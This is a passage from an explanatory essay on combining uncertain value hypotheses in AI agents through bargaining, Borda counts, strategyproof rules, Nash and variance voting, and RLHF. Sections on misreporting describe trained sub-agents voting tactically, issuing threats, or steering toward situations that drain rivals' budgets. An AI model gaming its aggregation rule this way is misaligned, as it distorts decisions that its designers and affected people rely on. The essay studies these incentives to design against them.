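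In Jenny's case, the gains are 19 on both views, so the units are equal. Letting two die loses 1 on the utilitarian view and gains 19 on the commonsense view, and she can make that choice without considering the donation again. In the first coin example, the gains are 1.5 and 0.5, so one unit on hypothesis 2 counts as three on hypothesis 1. The agent then picks (0, 1) from the first menu but is indifferent between (3, 0) and (0, 1) from the second, so it also has to remember how its plan breaks the tie.

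This makes the widest scope less impractical, because the designer only has to estimate how much each hypothesis would gain overall, not list every policy. A poor estimate could give a hypothesis too much or too little influence, but if the agent keeps the exchange rate fixed, it will not choose a series of decisions that is worse on every hypothesis than another available series. Bargaining then only sets the rate, and the agent uses it to maximize expected utility. Ecoffet and Lehman instead connect decisions through voting budgets that last over time.

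An agent might also accept the losses, which is reasonable when its decisions are alike. If both menus in the first coin example had offered (1, 0) and (0, 1), bargaining before or after the coin toss would give the same average, (0.5, 0.5). But when the stakes on a hypothesis vary greatly between decisions, the losses can be large, as they were for Jenny.

### Looking more closely before bargaining

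An agent can also learn that its options are more varied than it thought. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies "value refinement", which means dividing an option into more specific versions and evaluating each. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and at first think they can only fight over it or divide it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so each can have what they want. The agent managing the river might similarly find that the fields need water mainly in summer and the fish in spring.

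London and Mohseni prove that a single agent with settled utilities gains in expectation by refining its best option if refinement uses no resources. They assume that the option's current value equals its expected value after refinement, and that its refined versions might differ in value. The agent gains because it can choose the better version instead of accepting the average of both. If refinement uses resources and its benefits diminish, the agent should continue until the expected benefit of another step is less than the value of the resources that step would use.

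They also consider an agent with two conflicting values and no way to weigh them against each other. They prove that refinement has a positive probability of revealing an option that is best by both values, so the agent may not need to weigh them. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the agent assigns some probability to a range of such outcomes. The theorem shows that the possibility is worth investigating, but not that it is likely.

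London and Mohseni's bargaining theorem concerns two parties dividing a resource. Before refinement, the parties have the same utility function and get half each. They then discover that the resource has two components, which they may value differently. London and Mohseni claim that, under Nash bargaining, both parties can now expect strictly more than before. The gains are largest when the parties have opposite priorities. At the extreme, each gets all of the component it cares about, which can double both payoffs.

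The proof wrongly assumes that Nash bargaining never makes a party worse off when the set of possible agreements grows and the disagreement point stays the same. Plan E in the river example was a counterexample, and a similar case contradicts the theorem itself. Suppose the value of a share rises steadily until a party has three-quarters of a part, and then hardly rises. Before refinement, each party gets half of everything, worth about 0.67. Party 1 then discovers that it cares only about one part, while party 2 puts 60 per cent of its weight on the same part and 40 per cent on the other. Nash bargaining gives party 1 three-quarters of the contested part and party 2 everything else. Party 1's payoff rises to about 1, but party 2's falls to about 0.6. If the parties know that their priorities will follow this pattern but not which part will be contested, party 2 expects to lose from refinement.

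The theorem does hold if each party is equally likely to end up in either position. The old division is still available after refinement, so the product of the gains cannot fall. The average of two gains is never less than the square root of their product, so neither party's expected gain can fall. Both expected gains rise if there is any chance of a mutually beneficial trade.

A designer can remove the risk of loss without this assumption by making the old division the disagreement point for the new bargain. In the case just described, neither party could then fall below 0.67. Similarly, an agent committed to a policy that discovers options it hadn't foreseen can adopt any change that is at least as good as the policy on every hypothesis. But this gives every hypothesis a veto, including one whose credence has fallen almost to zero since the original bargain.

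## Who could gain by misreporting to the rule?

The rules described so far take the credences and each hypothesis's ranking or utilities as given. If the agent works these out itself, no one has a motive to deceive it. For example, a program that scores river plans by farm output will give the same scores whatever rule the agent then applies to them. Ecoffet and Lehman similarly note that it is hard to get people to reveal their real preferences, but that an agent representing an ethical theory can in principle calculate the theory's preferences.

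Misreporting becomes a risk when the inputs come from people or from systems trained to win. The agency in charge of the river might ask a farmers' union to supply the utilities for hypothesis 1 and a conservation group to supply those for hypothesis 2. Each of these *sponsors* wants the plan that is best on its own hypothesis and may lie to get it. The sub-agents that Ecoffet and Lehman train for Nash voting can also vote tactically, because each learns to maximize the reward under one theory.

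Credences can be manipulated too. Suppose a designer averages the credences of ten people. Nine have credence 0.55 in the farm hypothesis and the tenth has 0.3, so the average is 0.525 and Borda selects plan A. If the tenth person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 0.495 and Borda selects C, the plan it would also select from that person's honest credences alone. The median would prevent this because it stays at 0.55 whatever the tenth person reports. It would not stop a designer from entering whatever credences produce the result they want.

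### Insincere rankings

If both rankings are honest, Borda selects A, the worst plan for wildlife. The sponsor of hypothesis 2 can do better by reporting B above C above A. Plan B then scores 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45, against 1.1 for A and 0.45 for C, so B wins.

The farm sponsor may anticipate this and move B to the bottom of its own ranking. The table shows the winner for each combination of reports.

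| | Wildlife sponsor reports C, B, A (honest) | Wildlife sponsor reports B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| Farm sponsor reports A, B, C (honest) | A | B |
| Farm sponsor reports A, C, B | C | A |

If the farm sponsor guards against a lie that the wildlife sponsor doesn't tell, the agent takes plan C and the fields get no water. No pair of strict rankings is stable, because the farm sponsor can answer any report from the wildlife sponsor with one that makes A win, and the wildlife sponsor can answer any report from the farm sponsor with one that makes B or C win.

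The wildlife sponsor ranks B above A in both its honest and its false report. The lie works because C's position affects how Borda compares A and B, and Arrow's theorem shows how hard it is to avoid this kind of dependence on third options.

### Which rules are immune?

Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if no one can gain by misreporting to it. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, showed that the problem affects many rules besides Borda, and Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that select one option from the voters' rankings without using chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins. Asking for utilities instead of rankings does not help, because Gibbard's proof covers ballots of any kind.

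An agent with fixed credences that always follows its most credible hypothesis is therefore strategyproof, but it ignores all the others. A lottery can take the others into account and still be strategyproof. Suppose the agent draws two of the three river plans at random, draws a hypothesis with probability equal to its credence, and picks whichever of the two plans that hypothesis ranks higher. A sponsor's report now matters only when it decides between two given plans, so lying can't help. Each plan's chance is proportional to its Borda score, which gives A about 37 per cent, B 33 and C 30. The lie that worked before would now move 15 percentage points of probability from C to B, which is worse for wildlife.

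This lottery sometimes selects terrible plans. If plan F is also available, the agent has a 15 per cent chance of permanently flooding the fields, even though C is better than F under both hypotheses.

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that every strategyproof rule for turning strict rankings into lotteries is a random mixture of *unilateral* rules, where only one voter can affect the result, and *duple* rules, where only two options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must never select a dominated one, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule. Aanund Hylland later showed that this remains true even if the rule can use utilities as well as rankings, so the result also applies to every version of Nash bargaining.

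Random dictatorship is immune in this way only if the rankings contain no ties. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of the rule to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness. Ties would be common for hypotheses that only sort acts into permissible and impermissible. Lloyd's version, in which the parties can agree on plan B before the draw, would give each sponsor a reason to understate how much it likes B.

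### Distorted utilities

Under Nash bargaining, a sponsor can gain without changing its ranking. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the farm sponsor reports that plan B is worth 4 when it is really worth 7. Moving probability from B to A then seems to improve the farm level much more than it does, and the solution becomes a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of A and a 75 per cent chance of B. The lottery's true value for farms is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75, up from 7, while the wildlife level falls from 0.7 to 0.525.

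This lie can backfire. Reporting any value from 5.5 up to 7 changes nothing. Below 5.5, lower reports raise the true farm level, up to about 8.1. But if the report is below 3, plan B looks worse than a lottery over A and C. The agent then drops B and chooses A with 55 per cent probability and C otherwise, which is worth only 5.5 for farms. The sponsor can find that threshold only if it knows B's value under the wildlife hypothesis.

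Both sponsors can also end up worse off if both misreport. If the farm sponsor reports 4 for plan B and the wildlife sponsor reports 0.4, the agent again drops B. The resulting lottery is worth 5.5 to the farm sponsor and 0.45 to the wildlife sponsor, while honest reports would have given them 7 and 0.7.

By reporting 4, the farm sponsor claims that B is only as good as a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C, when it would really take a 70 per cent chance of A to match B. The sponsor is pretending to be more willing to gamble than it is. A risk-averse person has a concave utility function, so each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, when two parties divide goods under Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a party gains if its opponent is replaced by someone with the same ranking but a more concave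 utility function, so appearing risk-averse is a disadvantage.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, examined what parties should report under Nash bargaining. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarizes their finding that each party's best strategy is to declare the least concave utility function that fits its ranking, whatever the other party does. This assumes that everyone knows the rankings and that no one can claim to enjoy risk.

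Suppose the agent can divide 100 units of water however it likes. Utility is proportional to the fields' water under the farm hypothesis and to the square root of the river's water under the wildlife hypothesis. With credences of 0.55 in the farm hypothesis and 0.45 in the wildlife hypothesis, and no water for either as the disagreement point, Nash bargaining gives 71 units to the fields and 29 to the river. If the wildlife sponsor claims that its utility is also proportional to the river's water, the split becomes 55 to 45. Lloyd's property-rights approach would have given this split from the start.

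A party can sometimes gain by appearing more risk-averse. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement would. A more risk-averse party then needs better terms to accept the risk. Suppose only A and C are available, and the fallback is a safe plan worth 1 to farms and 0 to wildlife. Nash bargaining gives A a probability of 59.5 per cent. If the farm sponsor claims that the safe plan is worth 2 to farms, the probability rises to 64 per cent. So a sponsor may gain by understating the value of a compromise or by overstating the value of the fallback.

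With several goods to divide, parties can also lie about which goods they want, and no single report is best against every opponent. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, shows that for a class of rules that includes Nash's, lying can still lead to the allocation that two honest parties would reach if each took half of everything and they traded at market prices. This resembles Lloyd's approach with equal credences. But a river plan is more like a public good, because the same plan applies to both hypotheses. Kıbrıs finds that with public goods, some bargaining rules have equilibria that are worse for both parties than another available allocation, unless one makes further assumptions about preferences.

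Sponsors can still gain by misreporting even when the rule limits what they can report. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives an example in which every utility is 0 or 1, yet one participant raises its utility under Nash bargaining from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting.

But if the sponsors know each other's utilities, they can check each other's claims. Peitler designs a game for relative utilitarian bargaining with equal weights. Each sponsor proposes a plan and states what fraction of its greatest possible gain each hypothesis would get. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest total goes to the sponsors in turn. Each can accept the plan or reject it. A sponsor who rejects it receives the fraction claimed for its hypothesis, and the others get only their disagreement levels.

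Suppose the farm sponsor proposes A and claims fractions of 1 for farms and 0.5 for wildlife. The total of 1.5 beats the honest total of 1.4 for B. But the wildlife sponsor gets nothing from A, so it rejects the plan and takes 0.5, leaving the farm sponsor with nothing. In equilibrium, the sponsors all propose the same plan, which has the highest honest total. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because a sponsor's best move still depends on what the others do.

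### Threats

A party can also gain by making the fallback worse for its rival. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to bargainers who can make threats. Each first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and the two commitments determine the disagreement point.

The table shows the effect when only A and C are available, with credences of 0.55 and 0.45. Each hypothesis's fallback is on a scale where 0 is the hypothesis's worst plan and 1 is its best.

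| Fallback for farms | Fallback for wildlife | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 54% |

The farm sponsor gains most from a threat that would hurt only wildlife, but it also gains from one that would hurt farms half as much as it hurts wildlife. A threat that lowers both levels equally still helps it slightly. A worse fallback leaves more to gain from agreement, and the farm hypothesis gets 55 per cent of that gain because of its higher credence, so the wildlife sponsor would lose by making the same threat.

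Threats work only if the parties' behaviour can affect the fallback, so a designer can prevent them by fixing the fallback in advance. If the agent instead uses the worst available levels as the fallback, anyone who can add to the menu can make a threat just by proposing a plan like F. Ecoffet and Lehman raise a related worry about Nash voting but do not investigate it. A sub-agent might learn to steer towards situations with high stakes for its rivals, so that they use up their voting budgets. The rivals would then face real dangers, whereas a successful threat never has to be carried out.

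### People who train language models

Strategic reports are already a practical concern in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people called raters compare pairs of answers from a language model and developers use their choices to train it. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their choices. The paper cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard training in effect uses a Borda count when raters differ in ways the data do not record. In that case, a rater can have the same kind of reason to lie as the wildlife sponsor.

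Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse misreporting as an incentive problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each rater values an output by a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants to maximize the raters' average reward. Averaging assumes that the rewards share a common unit, but a common unit doesn't prevent manipulation.

In one example, rater 1 cares only about the first of two features and rater 2 only about the second. Output a has 0.5 of each feature, while output b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, the developer selects a, because its total value is 1 and b's is 0.75. Rater 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature exactly as much as rater 2 likes it. Their reports on that feature then cancel out, and b wins. Rater 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the raters' average reward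 falls from 0.5 to 0.375. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can reduce the average almost to zero by claiming to care about a feature that matters to no one.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, such a method cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it collects. They treat the outputs as candidates in an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater, whom all the others may disagree with, or choose between two fixed outputs, which everyone may dislike.

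Random dictatorship does no better. Suppose each of k raters has a favourite output worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth almost 1 to everyone. Picking a rater at random and choosing their favourite gives an average reward of only 1/k. The loss is smaller in the river case, because the compromise, plan B, provides only 70 per cent of the best level on each hypothesis.

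Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by assuming that the system can vary each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates every rater's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and selects the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about estimation error. A rater whose weight is above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. Estimation errors still leave a small incentive to lie, but it shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. With enough raters and data, the average reward approaches its maximum.

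This remedy would not help the river agent. Farm output and wildlife compete for the same water, so the agent can't vary them independently. The method also relies on the median being close to the average, which is a reasonable hope with many raters but not with two hypotheses. If we weight the two by credence, the median always matches the more credible one, and the agent chooses plan A.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues are more optimistic about strategyproof methods in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). They assume that preferences are linear in known features, which excludes many of the preferences that Gibbard's 1977 theorem allows and so leaves room for strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship, such as a separate vote on each query. They also show that random dictatorship does not require picking a person at random for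 every answer. A single model that varies its answers at random can give each person the same expected welfare as random dictatorship would, or come as close as one likes.

They find that even ordinary training on pooled comparisons becomes strategyproof if raters answer without random errors and the training queries match those the model will face in use. This is compatible with the Borda finding because their model chooses between two given answers with probabilities that reflect the raters' votes, much like the lottery over pairs of river plans. A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer from a long list is more like the Borda rule.

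Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare lost under random dictatorship has no upper limit in the worst case, because a few people may care intensely about something the majority weakly opposes. But the loss was limited in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, language model answers and trolley problems. In the first two domains, people mostly disagreed about how much the features mattered, not about which direction was better. The river hypotheses rank the plans in opposite orders, so that finding offers little reassurance there.

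Developers could also pay sub-agents to report honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful reports even when no one can check the right answer. But Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and a sub-agent trained only to protect wildlife would not value money. The nearest substitute is a limited budget of votes, under which a sub-agent that exaggerates now loses influence over later decisions.

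## What happened when such rules were built into learning agents?

Ecoffet and Lehman gave each hypothesis a limited budget of votes in what they describe as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. They tested it in gridworlds, small maps of square tiles that an agent crosses one step at a time. Each is a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch that diverts it towards someone else. In some versions the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley, or set off a "doomsday" event that harms many people.

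The agent's two value hypotheses are utilitarianism, which counts everyone who is harmed, and deontology, which counts only the harm that the agent causes. The table lists the rewards.

| Problem | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch: trolley hits one person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing: trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
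| | Switch: trolley hits two people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing: trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Switch: trolley hits one person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing: trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| | Set off doomsday | −300 | −10 |

### Nash voting

In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each hypothesis. These sub-agents all start an episode with the same budget.

1. Each sub-agent casts a vote for or against every available action. Votes can be of any size.
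2. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
3. Each sub-agent pays for its votes out of its budget. If it has overspent, the system shrinks its votes to fit what was left, and it has nothing for the rest of the episode.

The sub-agents train against each other. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own votes.

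Credence multiplies a theory's votes rather than its budget, so that splitting the theory into versions doesn't give it more influence. Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate the problem with a quadratic rule, under which a vote of size v uses v² of the budget. If deontology had a budget of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6, they could cast votes of 0.63 and 0.77, and utilitarianism would win. Splitting deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each would give it two votes of 0.45, or 0.89 together, and it would win instead.

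In the classic trolley problem, the more credible hypothesis determined the action regardless of X. Each sub-agent had only one decision to influence, so it used all its votes on its favourite action, however little was at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in each episode, with a new value of X for the second but no additional votes for the sub-agents. The stakes now had some effect on the first decision, because a sub-agent with little at stake in it could save votes for the second.

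The double problem includes a compromise option, switching, which is nearly as good as pushing on the utilitarian view and nearly as good as doing nothing on the deontological view. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never selected it, because the sub-agent with more credence could always outvote its rival and so had no reason to compromise.

Switching did sometimes win after a change in training pitted each sub-agent against a rival that might be pursuing utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial "altered deontology" especially opposed to switching. A sub-agent that does not know which theory its rival is pursuing cannot counter it exactly. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that tactical voting causes at least part of the failure to compromise.

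Nash voting differs from Nash bargaining because a Nash equilibrium can be worse for everyone than some other outcome, whereas Nash bargaining never selects a dominated option. If X is 10 and the disagreement point consists of the worst available levels, Nash bargaining chooses to switch in the double problem whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and about 0.89. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) describes a way to train one model on several objectives using both ideas. Training first looks for a competitive equilibrium, then takes the result as the disagreement point and maximizes the product of the improvements on it.

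### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method removes tactical voting by computing the votes from the hypotheses' own values. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward that hypothesis i can expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows the compromise policy. The agent takes the action that maximizes

p₁(Q₁(s, a) − μ₁(s))/σ₁ + … + pₙ(Qₙ(s, a) − μₙ(s))/σₙ

Here μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the actions available in s, and σᵢ measures how far the values typically lie from that average. Ecoffet and Lehman show that Nash voting leads to this formula if each hypothesis's votes must be a rescaled copy of its values, votes use up the voting budget in proportion to their square, and the sequence of situations is fixed.

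Variance voting chose the compromise in the double problem when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose. Multiplying deontology's rewards by 10 changed the decisions of an agent that maximized expected utility over the hypotheses, but not those of variance voting.

Variance voting was also sensitive to the stakes in the classic problem, even with a single decision. This is because σᵢ is an average over all the situations the agent meets, and in training X varied evenly between 1 and 10. If σᵢ were calculated from a single menu of two options, variance voting would simply follow the more credible hypothesis. For a rough calculation, we can reduce the problem to one choice between two actions. The utilitarian difference between them is X − 1, which has a root mean square of about 5.2, and the deontological difference is always 1. The agent then switches if its credence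 in utilitarianism is above 37 per cent when X is 10, but needs 84 per cent when X is 2.

The agent learns what counts as high stakes from its training. If the number of people on the track had varied between 1 and 100 during training, an agent facing 10 people would have needed 86 per cent credence in utilitarianism to switch.

The doomsday problem revealed a related weakness. Neither hypothesis favours doomsday, but making it available changed the agent's decision from switching to doing nothing in many cases. Doomsday has a reward of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. This stretches the utilitarian scale much more than the deontological one, so the utilitarian preference for saving X people shrinks. In the simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to switch when X is 10 rises from 37 to 78 per cent. Nash voting made the same decisions with and without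 doomsday. Removing dominated actions first would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third hypothesis that favoured doomsday would prevent its removal, even with very little credence.

### Difficulties in training

Ecoffet and Lehman also faced a problem that philosophers had not considered, because philosophers seldom treat decisions as long sequences of small actions. In one gridworld, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Standard Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best action will follow, so the utilitarian estimate for lying was too high because it assumed that the agent would go on to push. Often the agent lied, deontology then won the vote on pushing, and the trolley hit the people anyway. Utilitarianism rates this outcome as no better than doing nothing, and deontology rates it as worse. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed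 the problem by estimating each value from the action that the agent actually takes next.

The results are qualitative, and Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases they reported the result they judged most representative of the equilibrium rather than the one from the end of training. When they put two double trolley problems in one episode, Nash voting never settled, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. Variance voting was steadier, but they constructed a small problem in which it cannot settle, because whichever first action the agent prefers leads to situations whose spreads make the other action win.

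*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a later planning system that does not use votes. A designer can rank moral theories by priority, and a lower theory matters only where those above it do not settle the choice. One example sets a utilitarian plan to steal insulin against an absolute theory that favours waiting. Strict priority needs no common scale, but it leaves the lower theory with almost no influence, whatever the agent's credence in it. When theories have equal priority, the planner compares policies by arguments about how each would look in retrospect.

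### Preference learning as a Borda count

Many developers of language models already use one of the voting rules, Borda count, without having chosen it. To train a model on human feedback, they usually fit a reward model, which scores each answer, to raters' choices between pairs of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if those choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, the scores rank answers by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

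1. The reward model predicts the probability that one answer beats another from the difference between their scores. When the fit is best, each answer's predicted wins against all the others add up to its observed wins. (A small penalty on extreme scores modifies this but does not affect the order.)
2. Every answer faces the same field, so an answer's predicted wins increase with its score.
3. An answer with more observed wins must therefore have a higher score, and the average share of wins against the other answers is the Borda count.

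Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If these users make up 80 per cent of the total, and the information lowers each one's utility by 1 unit but raises everyone else's by 20, including it raises average utility by 3.2. But four in five raters prefer an answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. No method could reliably recover the average from such data, because comparisons show which answer a rater prefers but not by how much.

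In this example the disagreement is between people, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case closer to one agent with two hypotheses. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons reflect which answer is more helpful and others which is more harmless. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards) above a safe one.

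| Training data and method | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the proposed remedy, in which the reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that the raters were using different standards. Learning the range helped only when answers were compared by the bottom 1 per cent of their ranges, which in effect means judging each answer by the less favourable standard.

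### Maximal lotteries

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the Borda count with a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. Suppose two raters rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 over blue, though most raters put blue first. A maximal lottery is a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats. This means that if we draw one option from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least as many raters prefer the first option as prefer the second. An option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes gets all the probability, so here the rule selects blue.

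Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, to name a favourite colour from 2,048 simulated comparisons. With standard training, the model answered red almost every time, but it answered blue when they removed green. With a method that approximates maximal lotteries, it answered blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model trained with this method named each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one arbitrarily.

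They count the choice of red as a failure, which is reasonable if the five raters are people and the majority should decide. It is less clearly a failure for one agent with credence 0.6 in the second ranking and 0.4 in the first, because red is first or second on both hypotheses, while blue has a 40 per cent chance of being the worst. In the river example, a maximal lottery selects plan A with certainty, as Borda does. In the hiring case, where the comparisons form a cycle, it gives the mother a 20 per cent chance and the other two candidates 40 per cent each.

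The training method belongs to a family called *Nash learning from human feedback*, which is distinct from Nash voting and Nash bargaining. Two copies of a model compete to give the answer that raters prefer, and their equilibrium is a maximal lottery. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one version beat standard training 59.8 per cent of the time on a summarization task, as judged by a model trained to predict raters' preferences, though the competition makes training harder. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proposes avoiding the extra training by drawing several answers from an existing model, comparing them in pairs, and computing the equilibrium lottery over just those answers.

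### Borda by design

*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* deliberately applies Borda to data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The study uses answers from 51,122 people, who each responded to 13 dilemmas. It measures a person's credence in a principle, such as saving the most human lives or sparing pedestrians who obey the law, by the share of that person's answers that fit the principle. The credences in six principles then determine the seats in a parliament of 100 members, who give each option 1, 0 or −1 points.

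The researchers built one set of parliaments from individuals' credences, which resembles the case of a single uncertain agent, and another from the population's average credences. They judged Borda effective on average at respecting the principles, but the results varied widely between dilemmas and depended heavily on how they had defined each principle. The test of Borda was also limited because each dilemma had only two options, neither of them a compromise, so Borda differed from a majority vote only when a principle favoured neither option.

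A learning agent chooses a *policy*, which specifies what to do in every situation, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes voting rules workable with so many options by replacing counts of policies with volumes.

1. Describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point.
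2. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. The expected reward under any reward function is a weighted sum of the coordinates.
3. For each reward function, a flat cut through a policy's point separates the policies with lower reward from those with higher reward. The policy's rank is the share of the total volume on the lower side.
4. The policy's Borda score is the sum of its ranks.

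Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant does not move any cut, so the ranks need no common scale.

In the river example, this changes the Borda winner from A to B. With a single decision among three plans, the policies are the lotteries over A, B and C, which fill a triangle. Plan B is better than 70 per cent of the triangle on both the farm and wildlife hypotheses. Weighted by credence, B scores 0.70, A 0.55 and C 0.45, and no lottery scores more than B. The ordinary Borda count selected A because it did not account for how good a compromise B was. Counting every lottery as an option includes that information, but only a cardinal hypothesis can rank all the lotteries, so the method does not help with hypotheses that only rank plans. The percentages also depend on how the designer lists the actions. If plan A is listed twice, B's percentage falls from 70 to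 49 on the farm hypothesis and rises from 70 to 91 on the wildlife hypothesis.

Alamdari and colleagues study people with different reward functions and give them equal weight. One of their rules chooses the policy whose lowest rank from any person is as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that everyone finds at least as good as about 37 per cent of all policies. In the river case this rule selects B whatever the credences. Finding the policy that the largest number of people rank first is computationally hard, and they do not know whether Borda is equally hard, so they use general-purpose optimization software for both.

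The rules were tested in a simulation with five warehouses, where an inspector can visit one at a time to prevent incidents. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Maximizing the sum of rewards almost ignored one person and gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means everyone does equally well. Maximizing the lowest reward gave 0.29, and Borda and the lowest-rank rule each gave about 0.02. However, the size of each person's penalties was drawn at random, and the first two rules used those penalties without rescaling. The result shows how badly an arbitrary scale can distort a sum, but it doesn't show that rules based on volumes do better than relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's rewards before adding them.

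### Bargaining in language models

Some recent systems do use the Nash product. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses it to have a language model write statements that reflect a group's opinions. The method represents each person by a model of what that person would write, and a statement's utility to that person is the probability that their model would produce it. It finds the lottery over statements that maximizes the product of expected utilities, then generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time with probabilities that match the lottery.

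Such a lottery lies in the *core*, which means, for example, that 30 per cent of the people could not take 30 per cent of the probability, assign it to statements they prefer, and make some of themselves better off without making others in the group worse off. Blair and Larson confirmed this on an artificial tree with three choices at each of four steps. Neither a lottery with equal chances nor the single statement with the highest total utility was in the core. To choose one statement instead of a lottery, Blair and Larson maximize the lowest log-probability. Unlike the product, this requires comparing people's scores directly.

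Bargaining can also set the weights during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version for language models with several reward functions. At each update, the weight on a reward function is roughly one divided by how much the update improves it. Weights and gains are related in the same way at the Nash choice when credences are equal. But each bargain covers only one small update, so training may not lead to the policy that a single bargain over whole policies would select.

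A system may behave like a bargainer without being programmed to. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models trained repeatedly on their own outputs, as selected by people with different preferences. In simulations with two groups whose favourite outputs were far apart, the model ended up producing each favourite in proportion to that group's share, as weighted Nash bargaining does when only plans A and C are available. When the favourites were close together, the model moved to a single compromise.

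Another approach is to ask a language model to imagine the negotiation. A prompt in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) has the model list everyone involved and the possible actions, simulate a negotiation for mutual benefit, and treat the outcome as the moral answer. The prompt doesn't specify how much weight each party gets or what happens if they fail to agree, so the model has to supply both.

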